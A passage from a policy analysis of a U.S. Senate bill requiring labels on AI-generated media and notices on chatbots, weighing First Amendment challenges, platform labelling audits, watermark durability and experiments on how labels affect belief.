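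The best argument for the flag is that it would place only a small burden on platforms. Under AB 2655, a platform had to work out whether a candidate had really said something. Alliance Defending Freedom counted at least 866 candidates in the 2026 elections, and noted that users upload about 12,000 hours of material a day to the video site Rumble, whose staff review it by hand. Under the Senate bill, software could read the AI company's disclosure and display the flag, which would only repeat what the company had already stated. The flag would probably survive if a court accepted the milder test.

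Platforms would have a stronger complaint about their duty to fight the liar's dividend, because the FTC would choose the strategies. Few would object if the agency recommended a public information page, but if it recommended demoting posts that called genuine content fake, the government would be interfering with how platforms treat an opinion. *Moody* suggests courts would reject this.

The chatbot notice is the easiest to defend. It describes a product to the person using it, can be a single line, and alters nobody's creative work. In *Riley*, the Supreme Court rejected the compulsory statement about past donations but said that a state could make fundraisers disclose that they were professionals. The chatbot notice does much the same thing, since it also identifies who or what people are dealing with.

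FIRE objects that blanket notices would cover many ordinary, low-risk conversations where nobody needs a warning. That is a reasonable criticism of the policy, but a court using the lenient test wouldn't demand a perfect fit. The notice would be more vulnerable to a legal challenge where nobody was selling anything. An activist who ran an automated account as political theatre could argue that the government was compelling a political speaker to carry its message, and a court might apply strict scrutiny.

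### The decision that would settle the matter

The Supreme Court could settle most of the dispute by deciding whether the lenient test covers a factual label that a company must put on its customer's work. If the test applies, the bill's main duties would probably survive, provided the labels were modest. If it doesn't, the visible label would face strict scrutiny whenever the work wasn't commercial.

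None of the pending cases is certain to produce that decision. The Ninth Circuit can resolve the AB 2655 appeal under Section 230 without reaching the First Amendment, and xAI's case is about facts a company discloses about itself. A challenge to a state law that requires AI companies to label their output would be a better test. An appeals court's decision in such a case would be influential, but only the Supreme Court could bind the whole country.

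To overturn a speech law as a whole, challengers must normally show that its unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh its valid ones. Mendez didn't mainly apply this test to AB 2839, because he thought its discrimination by topic and viewpoint made every use of it invalid. The Senate bill is neutral on both, and courts would probably accept many of its uses, such as labels on advertisements. Most likely, the bill would survive a challenge to the whole law, but satirists and other artists would win protection in individual cases.

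If a court struck down the visible label requirement for everyone, the other duties could remain in force. The bill has no clause on what happens if part of it is invalid, but courts usually remove only that part when the rest can work alone.

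## Whether labels would reach the people who see the content

Even if the courts upheld every labeling requirement in the bill, viewers might rarely see a label. Honest companies would mark their output, but people who want to deceive can look for tools that add no mark, and many marks are lost before the content reaches viewers. Some critics therefore think labeling laws burden law-abiding companies and do little about fakes made to deceive.

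### The practical critics

The most detailed versions of this argument are about California's AI Transparency Act, not S. 4915. Techdirt's *California AI Bill Tells GenAI Startups To Nerd Harder* predicts that bad actors will opt out of disclosures, and describes cases where a disclosure would come too late or wouldn't prevent the harm. An employee who suspects that a video call is fraudulent can't upload it to a detection tool during the call, and students who make fake nude pictures of their classmates do serious harm with or without a label. Omaar (2024), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues in *California's AI Transparency Law Is a Misstep Other States Should Avoid* that the law misunderstands both AI and how people respond to deceptive media.

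The video call is a weaker example against the Senate bill because the bill would require a notice in the video itself, so the employee wouldn't need a detection tool. That only works if the fraudster uses software that complies with the bill. Techdirt is right that labels do nothing about consent, but that is a reason to have other laws as well as labels.

Other people would rather certify genuine recordings than label artificial ones. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, expects platforms to get worse at identifying AI content as it becomes more realistic. He thinks "it will be more practical to fingerprint real media than fake media", and suggests that cameras could cryptographically sign pictures as they take them. Engadget's *Instagram chief* objects that this would conveniently leave the problem for someone else to solve, and that the signatures seem very similar to the watermarks that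 have already proved unreliable.

Mosseri's prediction holds for software that judges a video by how it looks, but not for hidden marks, which are no harder to read in a realistic video than in a crude one. Signatures on genuine photographs would disappear in transit, as AI disclosures do. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the C2PA standard, points out that a file's history is not evidence that the file truthfully represents events. For example, a camera could correctly sign a photograph of a staged scene.

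The two approaches might work better together. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) notes that a platform could deter people from removing signed metadata only by treating content without it as suspicious. That would be unfair to photographers unless genuine pictures normally carried the metadata too.

### One video from generator to viewer

Suppose someone uses an AI app to generate a 20-second video of a dam bursting above a real town, then posts it as news.

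If the app's maker ignores its duty to add both labels, the video starts out unlabeled, and no later provision in the bill corrects that.

The person then saves the video, trims it and sends it to a friend, who forwards it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports that videos from OpenAI's generator Sora could lose their credentials when saved in the ordinary way. The bill is weak here because it doesn't directly require disclosures to be durable, and its tampering rules don't cover accidental loss. However, if the friend uses an AI tool to change the video substantially, the tool's maker also counts as a provider and must add a new disclosure.

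When somebody uploads the video to a large platform, the platform's software has to look for the mark and recognise it, which is harder when different companies use different watermarks. The AI company's duties to make its content detectable and to help platforms should reduce this problem.

The platform may also read the mark without telling users. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps run the C2PA effort, told Indicator, a publication about online deception, that platforms sometimes use the data internally and don't display it. To address this, the bill would require platforms to flag such content conspicuously.

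Finally, a viewer downloads the video and posts it on another site. The bill forbids the first platform from stripping the disclosure, so the copy should still carry it. But if the second site is too small to be a covered platform, it can show the video without a flag.

### How the losses compound

Losses at each step can add up. In a hypothetical example, 800 of 1,000 fake videos (80%) come from tools that comply with the law. If 70% of those keep their hidden mark until somebody uploads them, 560 remain. If platforms display a flag on 60% of those, 336 videos, or about 34% of the original 1,000, reach viewers with a flag. Even if platforms flagged every marked video, the share would rise only to 56%.

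The embedded visible label improves these numbers because it doesn't depend on the platform. Suppose half of the 800 videos from complying tools still show it when they reach viewers. If losing one mark doesn't make losing the other more or less likely, 568 videos, or 57% of all the videos in the example, arrive with at least one notice. If the same videos tend to lose both, the figure could be as low as 40%. The lower figure may be closer for deliberate fakes, since someone who cuts out a visible notice has a reason to remove the hidden one too.

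Critics would say that 80% is much too high for the fakes that do the most damage. If only 20% of malicious videos came from complying tools, the same calculation would give about 8% with a platform flag, and 10% to 14% with either kind of notice. So labels could reach most viewers of jokes, advertisements and careless reposts, but few of the people a determined fraudster is trying to fool.

### What happened when researchers uploaded marked files

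The large platforms already label some AI content, so researchers can measure the last steps of this process by uploading files they know are AI-generated.

The most recent known test is *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), an audit from Maastricht University and the University of St. Gallen. On 21 September 2026, the researchers used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. They posted them from new accounts on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and checked for labels after 24 hours. The platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%).

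Two of the files, both from the video company Luma, carried a visible watermark but no machine-readable mark that the researchers could find. Excluding those two files, the platforms labelled 34 of 52 uploads, or 65%. That is close to the hypothetical 60% above, but the test was small and the conditions were favourable, since the files came straight from the generator.

The results depended heavily on which tool made the file. All seven uploads from Google's Gemini got a label, but only one of seven from Kling AI did. Instagram and X labelled everything from OpenAI, while TikTok and YouTube labelled none of it, even though the files carried signed metadata and a watermark.

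Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded their posts again and found that the platforms had stripped most of the original marks. The main exceptions were the signals that Google's and OpenAI's verification tools can read. The bill would forbid this stripping.

Some labels are also hard to find. In a separate collection of 10,722 public posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues found that 40% of Instagram's AI labels and 18% of YouTube's appeared only in the post's description, which takes a click or two to open. Those labels would probably not count as conspicuous under the bill.

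The researchers examined 500 of the posts by hand. Among those found by searching for words such as "war" and "flood", 43 were deepfakes, and 14 of these (33%) carried one of the platform's AI labels. (Its closeness to the hypothetical 34% is a coincidence.) The deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views. The researchers counted only posts with clear signs of AI, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes.

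In the same sample, 31 of the 141 posts that were AI-generated or made with 3D graphics had a visible notice embedded in the picture, and 14 of those had only a small Gemini symbol in the corner. All but six of the 31 also had a platform label or a mention of AI in the caption. Viewers therefore learned little from the visible notices that they couldn't have learned from the label or caption, which is some evidence for the lower of the two estimates above. The bill might change that by requiring clear notices from every provider.

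Indicator ran a larger test in March 2026, with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* found that the result depended partly on the device used for the upload. The table compares the March figures with those from September.

| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 (Indicator) | Share labelled, September 2026 (Rijsbosch and colleagues) |
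|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About 33% | 59% |
| X | Not tested | 41% |
| YouTube | About 50% | 63% |

Instagram seems to have improved a lot, but the two tests used different files from different tools. Its low score in March may also be partly because Meta, which owns Instagram, did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to pictures from its meta.ai service. Progress hasn't been steady either. In March YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models, according to *AI disclosure on social media*, a summary by IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body. In September YouTube missed the one OpenAI video that the researchers uploaded.

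Results were worse in 2025. In its first audit, published that October, Indicator posted 516 AI images and videos on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools. In a simpler test the same year, Washington Post reporters made a video with Sora, confirmed that the file contained Content Credentials and posted it to eight platforms, according to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database. *Platform Transparency Falters*, a short account on a podcasting site, reports that only YouTube told viewers the video was AI-generated, and that its notice was hard to find.

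Even incomplete labelling reaches many people. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports that during 29 days in October 2024, users saw "AI info" labels on more than 330 million pieces of content on Instagram alone. The labels appeared over a trillion times, and people tapped or otherwise responded to them about 60 million times. But Meta counts a label as seen whenever it appears on a screen, whether or not the person notices it.

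Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, reported on 2 December that Instagram was making creators more responsible for labeling their own AI images and videos. That may help with honest creators whose files have lost their marks, but it won't help with people who are trying to deceive. The bill instead puts the duty on companies.

### Generators and downloadable models

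The best-known AI companies now mark much of what their tools produce. As of September 2025, only three companies, Google, Meta and Amazon, were known to use invisible watermarks, according to *AI Watermarking* (2026). A year later, Rijsbosch and colleagues found Google's SynthID watermark in files from OpenAI and the video company Runway as well, and nine of the ten tools they examined added a machine-readable mark. Some tools also add visible marks, such as the watermarks that The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media* (2025) described on videos from Sora and Google's Veo.

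Companies have been slower to provide tools for detecting AI-generated content. In August 2026, just after California and the European Union began requiring such tools, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked for them at 13 companies. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven had no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised all the images from its own AI tool. The Senate bill contains a similar requirement, and if it passes, companies may not be ready on the day it takes effect.

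None of these studies measures how much deceptive content comes from models that people download and run on their own computers. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) lists local use of open-source tools among the situations where provenance schemes fail. The bill's text is unclear, but the better reading is that it covers people who publish such models. Even then, it can't add a mark to the copies people already have.

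This gap may be smaller than it appears. Running a good video model at home takes a powerful computer and some skill, so many people use a website that runs the model for them. That website would have to label its output because it would be supplying a generative AI system to the public. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) explains that the European Union has also chosen not to exempt open-source systems from its marking duty. But a site run from a country that ignores both laws could attract the customers who don't want a label, and the FTC would have difficulty taking action against it.

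### How durable the marks are

Watermarks generally survive the routine processing of files online. *SynthID-Image* (2025), Google's paper on its own watermark, reports that the watermark withstands a wide range of changes to a picture better than earlier methods do. *Are Watermarked Images Editable?* (2026) found that two research watermarks remained detectable in nearly all images after compression, blurring or resizing.

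AI editing does much more damage to watermarks. In the same study, at most 42.6% of images altered by ordinary AI editing still had detectable watermarks after further processing. The researchers also built an editing method that preserves watermarks. It kept the same two watermarks detectable in at least 97.8% of images in most tests. Companies that make editing tools could therefore keep earlier marks intact. The bill wouldn't require this, although it would require them to add their own marks.

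Laboratory figures like these can't confirm the hypothetical 70% in the earlier calculation, because nobody is known to have measured how often marks survive the routes that real files take. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), researchers at the Chinese company Tencent, argue in their review *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* that durability should mean the chance that a mark survives the route its file is likely to take, not just a fixed set of laboratory tests.

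### How often detectors err

When a file has no mark, a platform can only use software that guesses from the picture itself whether AI made it. Figures collected by Jia and colleagues show that the accuracy of these detectors depends heavily on the test. CoDA, one of the best recent detectors, was right about 96% to 98% of the time on three standard sets of images. Its accuracy fell to 91% on images from 13 generators that were new to it, and to 78% on unfamiliar kinds of subject matter. Another detector, DRCT, scored 90% overall in a different test but 64% on images that had been digitised a second time, for example by photographing a screen.

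When most content is genuine, a large share of a detector's flags can be wrong even if its error rate is small. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 pictures are AI-generated and that a detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It flags 95 of the AI pictures but also 45 of the 900 genuine ones, so about a third of its flags are wrong. YouTube deals with this sensibly by letting creators remove a label that comes from its internal detection system, but not one based on more reliable evidence such as embedded data.

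General-purpose chatbots are a poor substitute for marks or detectors. The Decoder describes a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which OpenAI's ChatGPT failed to recognise 92% of fake videos made with Sora, another OpenAI product. Grok classified one clip as authentic because it supposedly came from "Sora News", a programme that doesn't exist.

### Music services that label without a mandate

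Although no federal law requires it, music services have started labelling AI tracks, partly because AI music affects whom they pay. Tidal announced in June 2026 that it would put an "AI" badge on wholly AI-generated music and stop paying royalties on it, according to Music Business Worldwide. Deezer detects AI tracks itself, while Apple Music and Spotify rely on declarations. Apple's system, which began in March, also covers compositions and artwork.

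Declarations work only if the people making them are honest, and many would stop declaring their tracks as AI-generated if a service paid nothing for those tracks. Tidal therefore needs a reliable way to identify AI music, and a machine-readable disclosure from the company that generated the song would help. The bill could thus improve a voluntary system even if its platform duties do not cover streaming services.

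In April, Spotify also introduced a verification badge for artists' profiles, which is closer to Mosseri's idea. At launch, Spotify excluded profiles that seemed to represent mainly AI-generated artists. The badge certifies the artist, which is much easier than certifying each recording.

YouTube later began introducing labels on its music service and in its main app, as Hutchinson (2026) reported on 14 October in *YouTube labels AI-generated music*. Two weeks after that report, Token Runner's *The Label That Isn't There* (2026) checked nine uploads by three acts that the music press had described as AI-made, and found no label on any of them. This is weak evidence that the labelling failed, because YouTube was still rolling out the labels, and Token Runner had found no labelled song, so it couldn't confirm that its method could detect a label. But it does show why an announcement isn't enough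 to establish that viewers see labels.

### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would come from running the same upload test before and after a legal duty takes effect. This is now possible in Europe, where AI systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to meet the EU's marking duty (*Watermarking*, 2026). The September audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues can therefore serve as a baseline, and repeating it in early 2027 would show whether anything had changed.

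A good repeat of the test would use the same tools and platforms but many more files, including some from little-known generators and downloadable models. Testers should save, edit and forward some of the files, as ordinary users do, before uploading them. They would need accounts in both Europe and the United States, since a platform might show labels only where the law requires them. They would also have to allow for other changes, such as Instagram's new requirements for creators, which coincided with the European deadline.

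Laboratory tests could supply the missing figures on durability. *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (2026) describes a benchmark with 160 combinations of eight kinds of watermark, five AI editors and four settings. Its edits are ordinary ones that don't target the watermark, so they resemble what most users do.

Somebody also has to run these tests regularly. Claire Wardle, a communications researcher at Cornell, told Indicator that researchers and regulators need regular audits and can't assume a system works because a company has launched it. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) notes that EU law doesn't require anyone to evaluate marks under a shared method or to audit them independently. The U.S. Senate bill has the same weakness. It wouldn't require companies to publish their labelling rates or admit an outside auditor, though Congress could fix this with a short amendment.

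Auditors should measure the labelled share of both test uploads and the deepfakes people encounter, because comparing the two would show where the system fails. If the share for test uploads rises from 61% to 90% but the share for deepfakes in public posts stays near a third, platforms are reading marks properly and most deepfakes are arriving without any, as the critics predict. If both shares rise, fewer deceivers are avoiding tools that mark their output than the critics expect.

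## Whether labels and chatbot notices change what people believe

Viewers may overlook a label, or read it and still believe the picture. A label can also do harm if it makes people doubt true stories or trust anything unlabeled. Researchers have tested all of these possibilities, mostly in online surveys, and the results depend partly on the medium. The bill covers images, video and audio, so experiments on written text are only indirect evidence about its effects. None of the experiments described below tested audio alone, such as a cloned voice on the telephone.

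### Whether people notice a label

Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, showed 30 people AI-generated and real portraits while tracking their eyes and recording their brains' electrical activity. Some portraits had no label, and others were labelled "Made with AI" or "Made by a human", sometimes falsely. A brain response associated with early attention was stronger for labelled faces. People's eyes also stopped on these faces more often and more briefly, but total viewing time didn't rise, so a label seems to divide attention rather than increase it.

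A false label seemed to make people re-evaluate the face, judging by a later brain response. But AI and real faces produced much the same brain responses, which suggests viewers had little in the picture to check the label against.

These people looked at one face at a time in a laboratory, and someone scrolling through a feed is more likely to miss a label. In two online experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025), each participant saw a single post with a small banner below the image, and some still said they hadn't noticed the banner at first.

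Blind people may miss labels. In interviews for *Signals of Provenance* (2025), sighted people liked a simple one-line label, but blind and low-vision participants often missed it because the page was hard to navigate with a screen reader. Another participant, using a phone, had trouble with a label that kept rotating out of view.

### Belief in false claims

Wittenberg and colleagues ran the experiments that most directly test the bill's kind of label, at least for images. In October and December 2023, they showed posts to 7,579 Americans. Every post had an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. One of the claims was about Donald Trump's supposed arrest, an example the bill's sponsors also cite. Some people saw no label, and others saw one of several labels. After answering unrelated questions meant to distract them, they rated how much they believed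 the post's claim.

Every label reduced belief. In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" reduced it by 0.14 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile of belief to the 44th. A label describing the image as manipulated reduced it by nearly twice as much, 0.27. In the second experiment, a label stating both that AI had generated the image and that the image could mislead people reduced belief the most, by 0.34.

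The plain "AI-generated" label had no significant effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post. That weakens the argument that people would have stopped sharing the fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon if it had been labeled. But the researchers measured only what people said they would do, and a fake attack may warrant more caution than most posts.

The bill requires the weaker kind of label, a notice that the output includes AI-generated content. It could hardly require AI companies to use the stronger kind, a warning that the content could mislead people, because a company can't know whether its customer will post a picture as news or as a joke. Courts would also be less likely to accept such a warning as plain fact.

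Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) also found a small effect in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. In April 2025 they asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union to judge 24 simulated social media posts each. When a false claim came with an AI-generated image, people correctly rejected it 82.1% of the time without a label and 84.9% with one. Most people already rejected these claims without a label, so there wasn't much room for improvement.

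### Belief in true claims

Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested whether labels help people judge claims or just make them distrust anything labeled. They used true and false claims with both AI-generated and human-made images. One group saw no labels, a second saw a label on every AI image, and a third saw labels that included some deliberate errors. The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the group that didn't.

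| Image | Claim | Example of a claim | Effect of labels on posts of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | False | A migrant mob stormed a hospital in Birmingham, England | Fewer people believed them |
| AI-generated | True | Lady Gaga would appear in the second season of *Wednesday* | Fewer people believed them |
| Human-made | False | Someone saw an unknown species in Chernobyl | More people believed them |
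| Human-made | True | Someone tried to save ballots from arson in Vancouver, Washington | No significant change |

Participants seem to have used the label as a shortcut, treating it as a sign that a claim was false. Overall, they became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, with their score falling from 0.47 to 0.41 on a scale where zero means guessing. The drop was barely statistically significant.

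The experiment may exaggerate how often labels would discredit true news. The researchers couldn't find enough true posts with AI images, so they took false posts and rewrote the captions to make them true. Most news agencies don't yet illustrate their articles with realistic AI images.

Labels have the same effect on text. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested news headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first study, an AI label lowered people's ratings of the headlines by about 2.7 percentage points, whether the headline was true or false and whether AI or a human had written it. Labeling a false headline "False" lowered ratings by 9.3 points.

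The likely reason, according to their second study, is that people assumed "AI-generated" meant AI had written the whole article. When the researchers explained that AI had only polished the style, or had written a first draft from a journalist's sources, the label no longer had a significant effect.

This could be a problem for the bill, which would require the same basic notice on a wholly synthetic picture and on a photograph with one AI edit that changed its meaning. Viewers might wrongly assume that nothing in the edited photograph was real. The bill would allow a company to avoid this by adding a few words about what the AI did.

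Explaining why AI was used may also help. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes research by Li and Lu in which people responded better to an AI-generated news image when a note said the image protected someone's privacy than when the note mentioned saving money or gave no reason. People still trusted the organisation more when it used photographs than when it used AI images.

Many experiments on labels recruit volunteers from online panels, who may not be typical of the public. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) instead used a probability sample of British adults, half of whom saw an AI label on a written article. The label again lowered perceived accuracy but had limited other effects.

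### Whether a label weakens persuasion

People can believe a label and still be persuaded by the content it describes. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages on subjects such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. When a label named an expert AI model as the author, 94.6% of readers believed it. Yet their opinions moved about as far as those of people who saw no label. The difference was 0.1 points, and a true difference of more than about two points is unlikely.

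The result is only limited evidence against the bill. The study tested written messages on subjects that don't divide people much, and the researchers had corrected the factual errors. A good argument is no worse because a machine wrote it, so readers may have been reasonable to ignore the label. Labels may matter more for fake photographs, which persuade people only if they think the photographs are real. The word "expert" in the study's AI label may also have made it more impressive than the bill's plain notice would be.

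*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports that misleading information about trickle-down economics influenced people whether the researchers attributed it to a human or to AI.

Video should be an easier case, since a faked confession is not evidence of anything. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 people. The researchers made their own deepfakes so that nobody would have seen them before. In the first two experiments, a fictional local official admitted to taking a bribe, and in the third, a fictional vegan influencer admitted to eating meat.

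Some participants first read a warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". Others read only a general warning that deepfakes exist. A control group watched a version of the bribe video in which slot machine noise hid the incriminating words. The table shows the share of people in the second and third experiments who thought the person was guilty and gave the video as a reason.

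| Video and warning | Bribe | Eating meat |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Deepfake, general warning | 62.5% | Not tested |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| Real video, no warning | 89.7% | 83.3% |
| Real video, general warning | 82.1% | Not tested |
| Real video, wrongly flagged as a deepfake | 65.8% | 78.9% |
| Incriminating words hidden | 10.4% | Not tested |

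In the bribe experiment, the specific warning removed about 63% of the deepfake's influence on average ratings of guilt. But about half of the people who read the warning still relied on the video, as did about half of those who said they knew it was fake.

The groups in the table had only 34 to 60 people each. The story was also fictional, so some participants may have treated the confession as part of the plot. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* describes two further experiments in which a specific warning only partly reduced judgements of guilt. Making the supposed witness seem unreliable didn't strengthen the warning.

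The bill's visible label would probably have less effect than these warnings did. Clark and Lewandowsky's participants read theirs before the video started, along with an explanation of what a deepfake is, whereas the bill would allow a small notice in the corner of the screen. Many participants also seem to have relied more on what they saw in the video than on the warning. Of those who read the specific warning and decided that the deepfake was fake, only 43% in the bribe experiment and 20% in the influencer experiment mentioned the warning as a reason. Most pointed to something in the video, such as a visual defect, and newer generators produce fewer visual defects.

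### What people infer from a missing label

Suppose someone scrolls through 1,000 realistic posts, of which AI made 300, and the platform has labelled 120 of those 300. That 40% labelling rate is slightly higher than in the September audit by Maastricht and St. Gallen, where a third of deepfakes carried a platform label. Of the 880 unlabelled posts, 180 are still AI-made, so a viewer who trusts every unlabelled post would be wrong about 20% of the time.

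Without labels, a viewer who trusted every post would have been wrong about the 300 AI posts, so labels help as long as they don't make people trust unlabelled posts more. But 120 of the AI posts are labelled and 180 are not, so the benefit would disappear if trust in the unlabelled posts rose by just two-thirds as much as trust in the labelled ones fell. For example, if labels stopped three in every 100 viewers from believing each labelled post, but led another two in 100 to believe each unlabelled AI post, the total number of mistakes would stay the same.

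Better labelling would reduce this problem but make each missed fake more convincing. If the platform labelled 270 of the 300 AI posts, only 30 of the 730 unlabelled posts (about 4%) would be AI-made. People would have good reason to trust unlabelled posts, and anyone who got a fake past the system would benefit from that trust.

It isn't clear how far people make this inference. The image experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggests that they do, because people who saw labels on some posts were more likely to believe false claims with unlabelled, human-made pictures. Earlier research found a similar side effect from warnings on fact-checked stories, known as the implied truth effect. But Altay and Gilardi found no significant effect of this kind from AI labels on headlines in either of their studies, even though they told participants in the second that any AI-generated headlines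 would be labelled. People may draw stronger conclusions from labels on pictures than from labels on text.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues also found that people believed more false claims with AI images when some of those images had no label than when all of them were labelled. A legislator would also want to know whether an unlabelled fake is more convincing on a site with labels than on a site with none, but this comparison doesn't show that.

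Many people are already suspicious of unlabelled content. In response to a leading question, 67% of participants who saw perfectly accurate labels said they had noticed unlabelled AI images, although there were none. In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment on policy messages, 39% of those who saw no label thought a human had written the message, 31% thought AI had, and the rest were unsure.

Labels may also matter more when people see many posts together. Mitrevska and colleagues describe an experiment in which Jakesch and others presented the same human-written Airbnb profiles as written by either a person or AI. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only when people believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. Social media feeds contain such a mix, so experiments with a single post could underestimate both the benefits and the side effects of labels.

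One remedy is to label genuine pictures too, so that a missing label means only that the picture's origin is unknown. Mitrevska and colleagues see a case for this.

### The liar's dividend

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether politicians gain by falsely dismissing real scandals as misinformation. Its five survey experiments, with more than 15,000 American adults, paired stories about real scandals with invented responses from the politicians. A false claim of misinformation raised support for the politician among voters of different parties. It also worked better than apologising or staying silent, according to a research brief by Williamson, *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*. The tactic worked against written reports but largely failed against video, and in one experiment a fact-check eliminated the gain.

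The finding about video is less reassuring now because the experiments predate today's video generators. Voters who have since seen many convincing fakes may find the excuse easier to believe. Incomplete labels would do little to refute it, because in the hypothetical feed above, a politician caught on tape could point out that a fifth of the unlabelled posts are AI-made.

A false label on genuine footage might help a liar even more than a denial. In Clark and Lewandowsky's bribe experiment, 90% of people judged the official guilty because of the real video, but only 66% did when it was wrongly flagged. The effect was much smaller in the influencer experiment, where the difference in average ratings wasn't statistically significant. The bill's tampering bans would cover some of these false labels.

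General warnings can also make real evidence less persuasive. Telling people that deepfakes exist lowered the average guilt rating for the real bribe video from 2.18 to 1.49, on a scale from −3 to +3, even though it didn't significantly change whether they thought the video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against such warnings. The FTC should consider this when it recommends strategies against the liar's dividend, because a banner reminding everyone about deepfakes is an obvious idea but could help liars.

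### Notices on chatbots

The closest evidence on the bill's chatbot notice comes from experiments on persuasion in conversation, and their results conflict. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports a study by Ballot and others in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. The conversations reduced belief in the theories, and reduced it more when people thought they were talking to a human. But Gallegos and colleagues cite a similar study by Boissin and others in which the AI was persuasive and the label made no significant difference.

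If Ballot's result is typical, a notice would make chatbots less persuasive whether their claims were true or false. It would reduce some of the influence of a scammer's chatbot, but also of one that a health service used to correct false rumours about vaccines.

Research suggests that people don't simply dismiss what a machine tells them. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 people. It found that AI and human communicators were about equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour, though AI did less to change what people intended to do. The experiments compared communicators and didn't isolate the effect of a notice.

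A notice is most likely to matter when people don't already know they are dealing with software. People who open ChatGPT know, but someone arguing with a stranger on social media may not realize that the stranger is a bot. A notice might lead that person to stop arguing, even if it didn't make the bot's arguments less persuasive. Many of these bot accounts produce only text, and the bill's definition of a chatbot may not cover them.

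Companion apps raise a different problem, because people can become attached to a chatbot even when they know it is one. Some legislators want chatbots to remind users repeatedly that they are talking to AI. Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* lists "regular disclosures" among the provisions it tracks in state and federal bills. A reminder might help someone who has begun to believe that a chatbot is conscious or in love with them.

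The argument against repeated reminders is that they could come at a bad moment. A lonely person describing suicidal thoughts might take "I am not a human" as a rejection and close the app before it suggests a helpline. This is plausible, but so is the idea that a reminder would prompt the person to call a friend. The experiments on conspiracy theories don't show which is more likely, because they measured belief in the theories, not attachment or distress.

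This dispute largely doesn't apply to the U.S. Senate text, which doesn't require reminders. It would apply if the FTC decided that a notice someone saw once, months earlier, was no longer conspicuous.

### The best-supported wording and placement

The plain label "AI-generated" has the best support for telling people how a picture was made. In the second experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues, people rated it much more informative on this point than a label with only a warning that the image could mislead. If a fact-checker has found a picture misleading, the platform should say so too, since the combined label reduced belief the most. A short explanation of what the AI did also seems worthwhile, although the best evidence for it comes from research on headlines.

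There is less evidence on placement. Höltervennhoff and colleagues describe a study by Gamage and others that compared ten designs with different positions, colours and levels of detail. All ten convinced people that AI had made or edited the content, but people trusted some designs more than others. The interviews in *Signals of Provenance* support a single line that stays in one place and that a screen reader can find. For video, Clark and Lewandowsky's results support a specific warning before playback. The two researchers didn't test a notice during the video, so it isn't certain that the earlier warning works better.

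A trial on a real social media platform could answer most of the remaining questions. For several months, the platform would randomly assign users to see no AI labels, plain labels or labels with a short explanation. Researchers would record what people shared and regularly ask some of them which claims they believed. These would have to include true and false claims from posts with and without labels, and some of the posts should be audio recordings. If labels increased belief in unlabelled fakes by more than they reduced belief in labelled ones, the platform would need to label far more AI content before its labels did any good.

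The trial would need roughly 6,300 people in each group, a number Instagram could find in minutes. That would give it an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, about a third of what Wittenberg and colleagues found for the plain label in their first experiment.

Timing is a bigger obstacle, because a covered platform could not lawfully withhold labels from a comparison group once the bill was in force, and the bill includes no delay that would leave time to run the trial first. The FTC could use its power to make exceptions to allow the trial. The bill's working group would be well placed to design it, since its duties already include studying how disclosures affect consumers.

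Reminders on chatbots need a separate trial. Researchers could randomly assign adult users of a companion app to see either a permanent notice alone or the same notice plus regular reminders, and track their distress, their attachment to the chatbot and the time they spend with other people. Clinicians would need the power to stop the trial if either group got worse. Because the bill requires only the basic notice, the trial would still be legal after the bill took effect.

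## Existing labelling laws and the choice between federal and state rules

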